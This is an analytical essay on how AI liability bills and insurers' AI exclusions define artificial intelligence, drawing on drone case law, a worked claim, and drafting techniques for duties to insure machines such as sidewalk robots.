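The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress in late 2026, targets developers of frontier AI, the most capable models. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Like the California and New York laws, it would apply to companies that are mostly able to pay damages, which reduces the need for compulsory insurance.

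The word "unintended" would be harder to interpret. If a user tells an AI agent to free up storage space and it deletes another company's backups, the user intended a deletion but not that one. If a criminal directs the same agent to delete them, the criminal intended the deletion but the developer did not. A court would have to know whose intention counts before deciding whether the backups' owner can claim from the developer, and the developer's insurer would need to know before setting a premium.

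## How insurers use definitions of AI to exclude claims

An insurer can write its own definition of AI into a policy without waiting for a legislature, or it can use a term without defining it and argue about the meaning after an accident. American insurers left the wording undefined for drones, but they are mostly writing definitions for AI. British rules override exclusions in motor policies, but general business insurance has no similar rules, so the insurer's wording usually determines whether an injured person has any insurance to claim on.

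### The wedding guest and the word "aircraft"

In April 2016 an employee of Hollycal Production, a photography company, was flying a camera drone at a wedding in Rancho Cucamonga, California, when it hit a guest, who lost the sight of one eye. Hollycal had liability insurance from Philadelphia Indemnity through a policy issued to the National Association of Mobile Entertainers. The policy excluded injuries arising from the use of any aircraft the insured business operated, but it did not define "aircraft". When the insurer refused the claim, the guest's lawyer replied that a camera drone is a piece of equipment because it cannot carry people or cargo.

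In *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance Company v. Hollycal Production, Inc* (2018), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California sided with the insurer. The judge took the ordinary meaning of "aircraft" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, "a vehicle (such as an airplane or balloon) for traveling through the air", and found that a drone fits it. That meaning does not require passengers or cargo, and remote control makes no difference. The judge also cited, only for comparison, the federal definitions that the FAA had used against Raphael Pirker's foam glider.

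A liability insurer normally has to pay for its customer's lawyers whenever the claim might turn out to be insured. The guest's lawsuit accused the photographers of carelessness in general terms, which could have left that possibility open. But the insurer already had emails from both sides describing the drone, and the judge held that these ruled out any insured claim. The insurer could stop defending Hollycal and recover the $17,062 it had spent on the defence.

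The ruling is a weak precedent. Neither Hollycal nor the guest opposed the insurer's motion, so the judge may not have had the chance to consider the arguments in depth, as Gallozzi, Cohen and Bender (2021) point out in *Insurance Considerations Amid Increased Use Of Drones*. California courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguities against the insurer, but the judge saw no ambiguity. An opponent could have argued that the dictionary entry was ambiguous, because it begins with "a vehicle" and the guest's lawyer had questioned whether a hovering camera that carries nobody is a vehicle.

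Hollycal might have lost anyway, because a second exclusion in the same policy removed cover for injuries from "any flying craft or vehicle". The judge did not need to rule on that exclusion.

By then the industry had better wording. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that many American insurers use, had issued an exclusion for "unmanned aircraft" in 2014. According to Gallozzi and colleagues, it began offering forms that cover drones at about the same time. Insurers have since followed a similar sequence with AI.

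### Verisk's three forms

Most business policies used to make no mention of AI, so they covered losses involving it like any others. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when general policies turned out to cover hacking losses that insurers had not priced in.

ISO now belongs to the data company Verisk, which released three optional exclusions for use from January 2026. Each is an endorsement, a page that an insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reprints them:

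- CG 40 47 is the broadest. It changes the commercial general liability policy, the standard American policy for harm that a business does to outsiders, and removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy claims.
- CG 40 48 changes the same policy but removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 changes a separate policy for products and completed work, which matters to manufacturers and contractors. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

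All three exclude harm "arising out of" generative artificial intelligence, which they all define as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that has "the ability to create content or responses". Their examples are written text, pictures, sound, video and computer code.

The word "responses" could extend the definition well beyond chatbots. A credit model trained on old loans responds to an application with a score, and an insurer could argue that this meets the definition because the list of examples is expressly incomplete. A policyholder would answer that the term is "generative" artificial intelligence, that every example is something a person could read, watch, hear or run, and that a bare probability is none of these. The policyholder has the better argument, particularly in a court that reads exclusions narrowly, but would not have needed to make it if the clause had stopped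 at "content".

The word "ability" also broadens the definition. A large language model that a company uses only to sort invoices into two piles still meets it, because the model can write an essay.

Verisk told regulators that it had drawn on government and NAIC definitions, but Gale, in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, could not find an existing definition that closely resembled Verisk's. Joseph Lam, a Verisk vice president, told Gale that businesses had used AI for decades and that customers saw unique risks in generative AI. That explanation could help a policyholder whose insurer tries to apply the form to an ordinary statistical model, if the court will look beyond the policy's text.

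### Berkley's copy of the OECD definition

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an exclusion it labelled "absolute". It is for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers; errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary insurance, which covers people who run pension and benefit plans. The exclusion's definition of AI is largely the OECD's.

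| Element | OECD, 2023 | Berkley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term defined | "AI system" | "Artificial Intelligence" |
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | Any machine-based system |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | The same |
| Key test | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | The same |
| Effect | Can influence physical or virtual environments | The same |
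| Autonomy and adaptiveness | A second sentence says that systems vary in both | Left out |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned separately | Added as an example, "without limitation" |

Gale notes that the addition closely resembles a definition of generative AI in a 2023 White House order. It makes the exclusion's definition look wider without widening it much, because the OECD's wording already covered systems that generate content. Its practical use is to prevent arguments that the exclusion applies only to older kinds of AI, or only to generative ones.

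More importantly, the form has nothing like the AI Act's second filter, and the European Commission's guidelines have no authority over an American contract. Gale observes that a statistical model might meet Berkley's test, so American courts could face the European dispute over regression without even non-binding guidance to settle it.

The definition then applies to a long list of excluded claims, which the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth reproduces in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The list begins with any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". It also includes inadequate AI training or policies, a chatbot's promises, statements to investors about AI, breaches of AI laws, and failure to detect content that somebody else made with AI.

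Under that last item, a company that uses no AI at all can lose its cover. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after fraudsters deceived its staff with an AI-generated imitation of company executives. If shareholders sued the directors of such a company for weak financial controls, a directors' policy with Berkley's exclusion would probably not cover the claim.

The word "alleged" also reverses a rule that usually favours the customer. An allegation that might bring a claim within the policy normally obliges the insurer to provide a defence, but here an allegation can take the claim out of the policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a claimant need only assert that AI was involved, however weakly. Many claimants will avoid doing so because they want a solvent insurer to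 pay them. But the Hollycal case shows that leaving a fact out of the lawsuit may not help if the insurer already knows it from elsewhere.

### Cincinnati, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia

Other insurers' early filings were less careful. Cincinnati Financial's definition starts with any technology that lets machines "mimic human thinking or learning", continues with the OECD's wording, and ends with the phrase "in order to generate derived synthetic content". If that phrase qualifies everything before it, the exclusion applies only to generative AI, and the OECD wording adds very little. Otherwise, the exclusion is about as broad as Berkley's. Gale asked Cincinnati about the wording, and the company pointed to its filings. A court that resolves ambiguities against insurers should choose the narrow reading.

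Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". This circular definition leaves the central term undefined, as "aircraft" was in Hollycal's policy. The insurance agents' association Big I notes in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that courts usually interpret undefined terms by turning to a dictionary or common usage. That is harder for AI than for aircraft because common definitions of AI refer to tasks that normally need human intelligence, and Gale points out that people revise their view of those tasks as machines take them over.

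The phrase also widens the definition to cover whole machines. A forklift with an AI camera that warns of pedestrians "uses" AI. If its driver reverses over somebody's foot while the camera is working properly, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the forklift and that the forklift counts as AI under the definition. A court might well reject this argument as absurd, but the wording leaves room for it.

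Philadelphia Insurance, the group that includes Hollycal's insurer, filed and later withdrew a form that defined generative AI as the content an AI tool produces, rather than the tool itself. Under that wording, an AI-written defamatory article would be generative AI, but the program that wrote it would not.

### What "arising out of" adds

An exclusion's definition of AI determines which machines it applies to. The phrase "arising out of" determines how closely the machine must be connected with the harm, and interpreting it loosely can widen the exclusion as much as a loose definition can. The law firm Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that an exclusion can apply even when AI is not the only cause of a loss. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the same warning about CG 40 47, and lists estimating, scheduling and safety tools among the tools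 builders use.

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. Levin says the exclusion could apply if that estimate contributes to a later claim. The estimate would contribute if the AI tool suggested too few steel brackets for a balcony, but not if the tool priced the brackets correctly and a worker forgot to fit them.

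American courts apply different causal tests. California courts have often required only a slight causal link. New York's highest court, in a 1996 case about an assault exclusion, asked whether the claim would exist but for the assault. Either test can exclude a claim only remotely linked to AI, and neither requires a court to decide whether AI was the main cause or whether the same accident would probably have happened with a human doing the work. Policyholders' lawyers therefore want to change the connecting phrase as well as the definition. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* advises companies to negotiate that phrase out of their policies and to add exceptions for incidental use.

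### How many policies contain these exclusions

Insurers in most of the American market must file new wording with state regulators. According to CSIS, The Information reported on 23 April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents.

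Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. All but 123 concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

These numbers measure permission to use an exclusion and are little evidence of how many customers have one. An insurer that files a form for three kinds of policy in 49 states could create 147 records without changing any customer's contract. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. The filing count is therefore not enough to support the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. However, filing counts can also miss "surplus lines" insurers, which take unusual risks and can generally change their wording without state approval.

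Nobody seems to know how many insurers are adopting Verisk's AI exclusion forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that a Verisk vice president could not say. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately, but Testudo's sales depend on that happening. In November, Lucas (2026) told brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked theirs.

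Insurance Journal also reported that no leading court case had yet shown how judges would read the exclusions. In its December issue, Lyons still describes the disputes as yet to come. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects the first ones to involve directors' and professional policies. These policies have the broadest exclusions, and shareholders already sue over companies' statements about AI.

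### The insurers' reasons

Insurers worry most that one mistake could produce many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's error that leads to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Insurers fear that one AI failure could cause many claims at once. If an insurer has 10,000 customers who each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, it can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always see between 70 and 130. If all 10,000 instead rely on one model that has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere, the average is still 100 claims a year. But the insurer would typically see none for decades and then 10,000 in one year, and premiums collected for 100 claims would not cover them.

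Insurers also lack information. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market found that they relied mostly on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI. Past losses are a poor guide to future ones because they range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, though the percentage is that high mostly because there were so few in 2021. Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an underwriter may refuse to insure a business at all.

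These are good reasons for an exclusion, but the definitions do not match them closely. Insurers fear simultaneous claims from models that thousands of companies share. A small regression that a factory fits to its own records cannot cause losses at thousands of other companies, yet Berkley's definition probably includes it. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods, producing thousands of identical claims. That system learned from data but creates no text or pictures, so Verisk's form may not exclude the claims unless "pass" counts as a response. Gale also doubts that exclusions aimed at generative AI would apply to discrimination by hiring software, another well-known AI risk.

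### The policyholders' objections

In October, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach and warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Hunton Andrews Kurth complains more specifically that few of the brokers, risk managers, claims staff and judges who deal with the policies can tell whether a particular program "infers".

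Courts tend to interpret unclear policy wording against the insurer, which can help the customer. But a company that has to pay surgery bills and lawyers this year gets limited help from a good argument that a court may accept in three years. Small companies are also more likely to give up or settle for less.

Shumaker objects that the new exclusions depend on the mechanism that caused a harm, while businesses buy liability insurance by thinking about the harm itself, such as an injured customer or a professional error. A company can usually list the kinds of harm it might do, but it may not know which of its suppliers recently added a language model to their software. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that the exclusion may apply even when a company relied on somebody else's tool.

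CSIS fears that companies will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it. There is little sign of that so far, and a survey that insurance agents often cite found that 95% of American companies were using generative AI. But most of those companies adopted it when their insurance policies did not mention AI, so the exclusions have not yet had much chance to affect that decision.

### What separate AI policies offer

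A customer who loses AI cover can try to buy it back. Testudo, which sells through the Lloyd's market, designed its policy around Verisk's exclusion. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the policy covers other people's financial losses from AI errors, defamation and intellectual property claims, bodily injury, property damage, and accidental disclosure of data. It is meant for companies that use AI they buy from others. Testudo did not initially plan to insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service or customise it for others.

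Other insurers offer narrower products or add AI cover to existing ones. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation of the tool. Armilla sells cover for certain AI risks in partnership with Lloyd's, and in June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be plenty for most small businesses but very little for a leading AI developer.

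The timing of cover can differ too. Testudo's policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims that arrive while it is in force. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen while they are in force, even if the lawsuit comes later. A company that buys AI cover for 2026 and lets it lapse could have no insurance for a 2026 injury if the victim sues in 2028.

A second gap arises when the two policies define AI differently. Testudo told a trade paper that its cover matches the Verisk exclusion, which suits customers whose general insurer used Verisk's form. If the general insurer used Berkley's definition instead, a statistical model could count as AI under the exclusion but not as generative AI under the replacement policy. Both insurers could then correctly refuse the same claim.

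### An invented claim: the cleaner and the bottling line

A bottling company uses scheduling software to decide when contractors clean its machines. The software contains a logistic regression fitted to two years of production records, and it books a cleaner whenever the estimated chance that a line will be running is below 2%. One night it estimates a 1.5% chance for ten o'clock and books a cleaner for then. A late order comes in, a supervisor restarts the line without checking that it is empty, and the cleaner loses a hand.

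The cleaner works for an outside firm. This matters because general liability policies normally exclude injuries to the insured company's own employees, which workers' compensation covers instead. His employer's workers' compensation insurance pays some of his bills, and he sues the bottling company for a further $1.3 million. The bottling company has $600,000 of its own and a $1 million policy that pays for lawyers in addition to the $1 million.

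| The bottling company's policy | Is the software inside the definition? | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General liability, no AI exclusion | Irrelevant | The insurer defends the company and pays $1 million |
| The same with CG 40 48 | Doubtful | The insurer pays, because this form does not remove bodily injury |
| The same with CG 40 47 | Doubtful, and the company has the better argument | The insurer probably pays, perhaps after a lawsuit |
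| The same with an exclusion using Berkley's definition | Very probably | The insurer probably refuses |
| Directors' or professional policy with Berkley's own form | Very probably | No payment, but such policies rarely cover physical injuries anyway |

Without an exclusion, the cleaner receives $1 million from the insurer and $300,000 from the company. If an exclusion applies and the company spends $200,000 on its own lawyers, it has $400,000 left to pay the cleaner, which is $900,000 less than the court awarded him.

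Under CG 40 47, the dispute is whether a probability, or the booking that follows from it, counts as "content or responses". Until that is settled, the insurer would probably have to provide a defence, but it could reserve the right to reclaim defence costs, as Philadelphia Indemnity did. Some states would not let it reclaim them.

The case becomes much harder for the company if its supplier has updated the software so that a language model writes the message telling the cleaner where to go. The language model is plainly generative AI, though it made no mistake and accurately passed on a booking that the regression had already made. The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of the message because it sent the cleaner to the machine. The company would reply that a text message from a clerk would have sent him to the same place at the same time. A court that requires only a slight causal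 link could accept the insurer's argument. The result is uncertain even under a but-for test, because judges may disagree about whether to assume that a clerk would otherwise have sent the message.

Berkley's definition makes the first argument much easier for an insurer, because the software infers from its input a prediction that influences a physical place. The company could resist only by arguing that a regression does not "infer", or that the supervisor's carelessness was an independent cause. The independent-cause argument has some support in California, where the state Supreme Court in 1973 made a home insurer pay for a shooting in a moving car despite a motor vehicle exclusion. The court reasoned that the owner's careless alteration of the gun was a separate cause of the injury. The supervisor's mistake may be less separate, since the cleaner was inside the machine only because the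 software had sent him there.

Berkley did not write its form for general liability policies, so the fourth row applies only if another insurer has borrowed the definition. The form as written is more likely to matter when the bottling company tries to recover its losses from the software supplier. That would be a claim for professional error, and if the supplier's errors and omissions policy has the exclusion, the supplier would have to pay from its own funds. The supplier's contract may also limit what it owes. AI vendors commonly cap liability at twelve months of fees, which would be $24,000 for a supplier that charges $2,000 a month.

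## Drafting techniques and how each performs on the cases

Nobody disputes how the cleaner lost his hand, but lawyers could argue for years over whether the bottling company's scheduling software is "generative artificial intelligence". The American legal scholars Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, think legislators should stop writing definitions that invite such arguments. They doubt that robots and AI have a right definition, because the technology keeps changing and robots are becoming harder to tell from people and ordinary machines. They say California defined social media "bots" so broadly that a person might count as one for owning a smartphone. Insurance Journal (2019) repeats another of their examples, a federal computer security statute from the 1980s that technically treats many refrigerators as "federal interest computers".

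### Regulating conduct or defining risks

Casey and Lemley mainly advise regulating "verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. A 2016 US statute against ticket touts does this. According to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, it bans getting round a ticket site's security measures, so a court can apply it without deciding what a bot is. The EU's Product Liability Directive has a similar advantage, because it includes all software and bases liability on a defect.

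Some laws have to distinguish robots from other things. For those, Casey and Lemley want courts to decide case by case according to how a thing functions, much as Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behaviour. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, also rejects "AI" as the word that should set a law's scope, but believes legislators can define something better. He starts with six requirements for a legal definition. It should be precise, and neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. People without expert knowledge should be able to understand it and apply it without much effort, using information they normally have. It should also still work as technology advances.

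Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement. Many include game-playing programs, which need no regulation. Definitions that require a system to achieve goals can leave out a self-driving car because it fails to recognise pedestrians. He would instead define the sources of risk, which he sorts into how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. A law could combine these, for example by covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and built with supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples.

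Each condition joined with "and" makes the law narrower. A police force could fall outside Schuett's example definition by using facial recognition built with a different technique, even if it misidentified the same people. Schuett himself judges that all three kinds of definition are under-inclusive, and combining them this way makes that problem worse.

Logistic regression is a simple statistical method, but it also fits Schuett's definition of supervised learning because it learns from labelled past cases. Schuett suggests that recruitment software poses less risk if it uses a simple statistical approach than if it uses supervised learning, but this distinction cannot classify the first lender's scorecard. The second lender's scorecard is identical and refuses the same applicants, but it involves no learning.

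In a revision written after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Schuett called the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell". He argued that two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses, determined its scope. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes the techniques annex, which named machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical approaches. That annex would have settled whether regression counts as AI, but legislators dropped it from the final Act, so the definition now depends heavily on the word "infers".

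### What insurers and victims need to know in advance

Rules about conduct work better for liability than for insurance. A court deciding whether somebody was careless judges conduct after the accident and seldom needs to know whether the machine was a robot. A duty to insure applies before any accident, so the owner must know whether to buy a policy and the insurer must know what it is pricing. Schuett quotes the EU Court of Justice's 2009 statement that rules must let people "know precisely the extent of the obligations which are imposed on them".

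If courts settle the definition, people may wait decades to learn what it covers. In the Slovenian tractor case, the Court explained the 1972 directive's wording only in 2014. Until then, most owners of machines used only on private land had no practical way of learning that they might need insurance. Schuett argues that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem, since their decisions would have to meet the same requirements. He accepts that lawyers trained in common law countries, where courts develop much of the law, may be more comfortable with that approach.

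Vagueness does more damage in a duty to insure than in an exclusion, because an owner who wrongly decides that an unclear duty does not apply may leave the victim with no policy at all. An unclear exclusion at least leaves a policy whose coverage can be disputed.

Casey and Lemley's fallback, a short-lived definition written by a regulator, answers much of this objection. Motor and business policies commonly run for a year, so an insurer can cope with a definition that changes every few years if it has enough notice.

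### Nine techniques

The wording in this table is illustrative.

| Technique | Wording it needs | Error it reduces | Error it can add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate definitions | "In this Part, 'robot' means..." | Over-inclusion caused by a borrowed word | Machines that meet one definition and miss another |
| Activity or harm as trigger | "A business that decides loan applications by a score..." | Under-inclusion of new or simple technology | Disputes about what somebody was doing |
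| Threshold | "...that weighs more than 5 kg fully loaded" | Over-inclusion of harmless machines | Dangerous machines just below the line |
| Official list | "...that appears on the minister's list" | Both errors, if somebody checks each machine | Under-inclusion of machines not yet listed |
| Defined exemption | "'Model aircraft' means..." | Over-inclusion | Under-inclusion, if the exempt word is wide |
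| Power to amend | "The minister may change Schedule 1 by regulations" | Either error, as machines change | Risks that nobody has priced |
| Limit on exclusions | "A term that restricts cover by reference to... has no effect" | Policies that omit what the duty requires | Insurers that refuse to sell |
| Guarantee fund | "The fund must pay if no insurer does" | Unpaid victims of either error | Careful owners paying for careless ones |
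| Review date | "This exemption ends in five years unless renewed" | Outdated wording | Uncertainty about the next version |

### Separate definitions, activities and thresholds

If European legislators had written a separate insurance definition for drones, a photographer filming a house for an estate agent would not need terrorism cover designed for airlines. But separate definitions for insurance and liability can cover different vehicles. In Germany the duty to insure starts at a lower speed than the keeper's strict liability, so someone injured by a 15 km/h delivery robot may get nothing from the operator's policy because they cannot prove negligence. Wherever a law imposes strict liability, it should also require insurance.

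Regulation can safely go further than both. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the operator, Coco, says an error made several robots change route at once as they left their station. A city has good reason to control such incidents, but a liability insurer pays only if someone is hurt or suffers a loss. South Korea uses small fines for minor violations, such as 30,000 won (about $23) for an operator whose robot jaywalks (The Korea Times, 2023).

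A trigger based on activity can cover both lenders, because both use a score to decide loan applications. But the drafter has to define where the activity begins and ends. The British volunteers who use drones to look for lost dogs still don't know which side of such a line they fall on.

Harm is a workable trigger for liability, but a duty to insure that starts with the first injury comes too late for the first victim. Legislators therefore have to base the duty on predicted harm, and a phrase such as "any system that poses a significant risk" gives an owner little help in deciding whether the duty applies. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act's criteria are often abstract, which leaves part of the assessment to the companies that supply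 or use a system. If a duty to insure worked the same way, those companies would in effect decide whether they had to insure.

Thresholds replace that judgment with a measurement, but they produce some wrong results. The EU's limits for vehicles, for example, exempt a fast 24 kg machine but include a slower 30 kg one that would do less harm. A kinetic energy limit of 300 joules would reverse both results, but owners would have to calculate the energy from the fully loaded weight and top speed, which is harder than reading a label.

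South Korea gets some of the benefit of an energy limit by setting speeds according to weight. *The utilization of outdoor mobile robots for delivery, patrol* (2023) gives a maximum weight of 500 kg and speed limits of 5 to 15 km/h. If the heaviest robots get the lowest limit, a 500 kg robot carries about 480 joules, slightly less than a 60 kg robot at 15 km/h. An energy limit still doesn't address some dangers, such as a 500 kg machine crushing a person against a wall at walking pace.

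### Lists and exemptions

The British list of automated vehicles makes clear to a crash victim whether a car counts as automated, but it leaves out a visitor's foreign car that can drive itself. According to a BBC report quoted by Slashdot, the Law Commissions wanted no "sliding scale" between driver assistance and self-driving. Insurers benefit from a yes-or-no answer, as long as somebody keeps the list current.

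Who must act before a machine is listed matters as much as what the list contains. In Britain, a minister decides. In Japan, robots that meet size and structure requirements have been able to use public roads since April 2023 if the operator notifies the authorities, according to the industry ministry, METI. South Korea requires a safety certificate. *HyundaiMotor's Robot Hits the Streets* (Shin, 2026) reports that Hyundai's MobED Pro received one in June but was still barred from pedestrian crossings.

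Washington State uses a list of delivery robots, but the duty to insure them doesn't depend on it. The Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2019) requires a business to list each robot every year and pay $50 for it. The duty to insure comes from the statute's definition, so a business that forgets to list a robot must still insure it. The list is weak evidence of insurance, because the operator states whether it has the required policy by answering yes or no on the Washington State Department of Licensing's form.

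A list can also exempt machines from a duty. If every pavement robot needed insurance until a regulator listed its model as harmless, the manufacturer would bear the cost of any delay and would have a reason to submit test results. When a list grants rights to victims, delay harms people who cannot press for a faster decision because they do not yet know they will be injured.

Three competing readings of "model aircraft" show that a named exemption needs its own definition. Other exemptions depend on who owns the vehicle, so they do not need to describe the machine. The current British motor insurance rules in *Part VI Third-Party Liabilities* exempt vehicles that belong to county councils. This exemption fits Faure and Li's insolvency test because councils can normally pay for the harm their drivers cause. Until 2019, British law also let private owners deposit a fixed sum with the courts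 instead of insuring. That option would suit a rich robot company, but one bad accident can use up the deposit.

### Changing the wording later

A power to amend lets ministers correct a definition without a new Act. The Commission's original AI Act proposal included such a power for the list of high-risk systems. That power partly answers legal scholar Martin Ebers's complaint, reported in *Bounding the Black Box*, that the Act's risk categories are predefined and inflexible. The EU's aviation insurance regulation, which still does not define "model aircraft", illustrates the problem with leaving an error uncorrected.

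A minister's power to change a threshold needs a notice period. If a minister lowered a weight threshold from 25 kg to 10 kg with immediate effect, the owner of a 15 kg robot would be uninsured, and its insurer would not have priced the risk. A year's notice would let most owners add the cover at renewal, but anyone injured by such a robot during that year would not be protected by the insurance requirement.

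Review dates make somebody look at the wording even when nobody is complaining. South Korea's robot statute has an article on re-examining its rules, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2025) contents list. A legislature can go further and make a provision expire unless it is renewed. That is risky for a duty to insure, because if parliament is too busy to renew the duty, victims lose their protection. Expiry works better for an exemption, because if nobody renews it, more people must insure, and they have a strong reason to complain.

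### Legal limits on what a policy may exclude

Careful definitions are wasted if an insurer can sell a policy that technically meets the duty to insure but excludes the likely accidents. Britain prevents this with a list of forbidden restrictions in *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 148*. The list covers the driver's age, the state of the vehicle, the number of passengers, the weight of the goods, engine power, and any "particular apparatus" on the vehicle. The section also overrides conditions about what the customer does after the accident, such as reporting it within two days.

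Section 148 lists only restrictions that its drafters knew about. Suppose a motor insurer excluded injuries arising from any use of AI. If the software ran on a computer in the car, a victim could argue that the clause restricts cover by reference to apparatus on the vehicle. If it ran on a distant server, that argument would probably fail. The law firm DWF's *Changes to Road Traffic Act 1988 and declarations of policy avoidance* confirms that insurers can still use breaches outside the list to improve their position. In motor insurance the victim can usually claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau instead, but a similar list for robots would need a similar body.

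By contrast, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Liability Insurance Required; Misdemeanor* (2023) makes it an offence for an owner to fly an uninsured aircraft and allows only the exclusions that another statute permits. That statute, Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Aircraft Insurance* (2024), lets insurers set conditions on the aircraft's certification, the pilot's certification and experience, and how the aircraft is used. An insurer may not refuse a claim merely because the flight broke aviation rules.

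Any new exclusion is therefore invalid unless it fits one of the four categories. The category for limits on use is broad enough to cause problems, because an insurer could prohibit the customer from using the aircraft with AI navigation, and a court might accept that as a limit on use.

Minnesota also restricts exclusions by cause. Midwest Flyer's *Aircraft Insurance Coverage* warns pilots that general exclusions can defeat a claim whether or not the excluded circumstance caused the loss. In 2008, Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 182--H.F.No. 2898* tightened the rules on denying claims. Under the statute, an insurer can now refuse a claim over something the customer did, or failed to do, only if it had a "direct causal connection to the loss". If another aircraft hits a pilot's parked plane, his lapsed paperwork should not defeat the claim.

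Legislators could borrow that test for AI exclusions. In the bottling company's case, the insurer might invoke the exclusion because a language model passed on a booking, even though it did so accurately. A direct-cause test would make that argument much weaker, since the model did not make the mistake. The test would not help if the insurer relied instead on the regression that chose the time, which may have been a direct cause.

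Minnesota's rules were written for crewed aircraft. One provision forbids insurers to exclude injuries to passengers or bystanders, but only for aircraft "equipped with passenger seats", so somebody hit by a drone must rely on the general limit on exclusions. The offence of flying uninsured also narrows the gap left by the state's drone amendment, because owners must still have cover for property damage, although the minimum amount may now be zero. Read literally, the offence applies to any aircraft based in the state, including those of hobbyists who no longer have to register.

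Broad bans on exclusions can produce lawsuits too. According to FindLaw, one dispute reached Minnesota's Supreme Court after a lower court struck down a standard exclusion for employees injured at work. The exclusion had a legitimate purpose, since workers' compensation normally covers such injuries. A ban can also drive insurers out of a market. Drafters can reduce that risk by letting the insurer recover from a customer who broke the terms, as section 148 does.

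### A guarantee fund for the remaining cases

A compensation fund covers losses that drafting errors leave uninsured, so its scope should be wider than the duty to insure. If it pays only when somebody has broken that duty, the wedding guest injured by the photographer's drone would get nothing, because the photographer had an ordinary business policy and no duty to insure the drone.

A compensation fund can cost little. In the invented market of 10,000 AI systems, a levy of about €19 on each of the 9,980 compulsory policies would cover the losses that the definition left uncompensated. Operators outside the definition would contribute nothing and know that the fund protected their victims, so the fund should be able to recover its payouts from them, up to the full value of their assets.

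### Drafting an insurance clause for sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots make a good test because legislators have already tried to define them. The purpose here is to compensate people injured in public places by a business's machine that has nobody with it to stop it. The first draft adapts Washington's definition:

> A business must hold at least $100,000 of liability insurance for its sidewalk robots. A "sidewalk robot" is an electrically powered device that is intended mainly to carry goods on sidewalks, weighs less than 120 pounds empty, travels at up to 6 miles per hour, and has automated driving technology.

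The six test machines are imaginary. A supermarket's delivery robot weighs 60 kg and travels at 6 km/h. A disabled woman steers her own powered wheelchair. A child has a 2 kg radio-controlled truck. A gardening firm's robot mower crosses the sidewalk between two front lawns. A courier company's cart has no automation, and a worker in another city steers it by video. A 180 kg security robot patrols the paths of a shopping centre.

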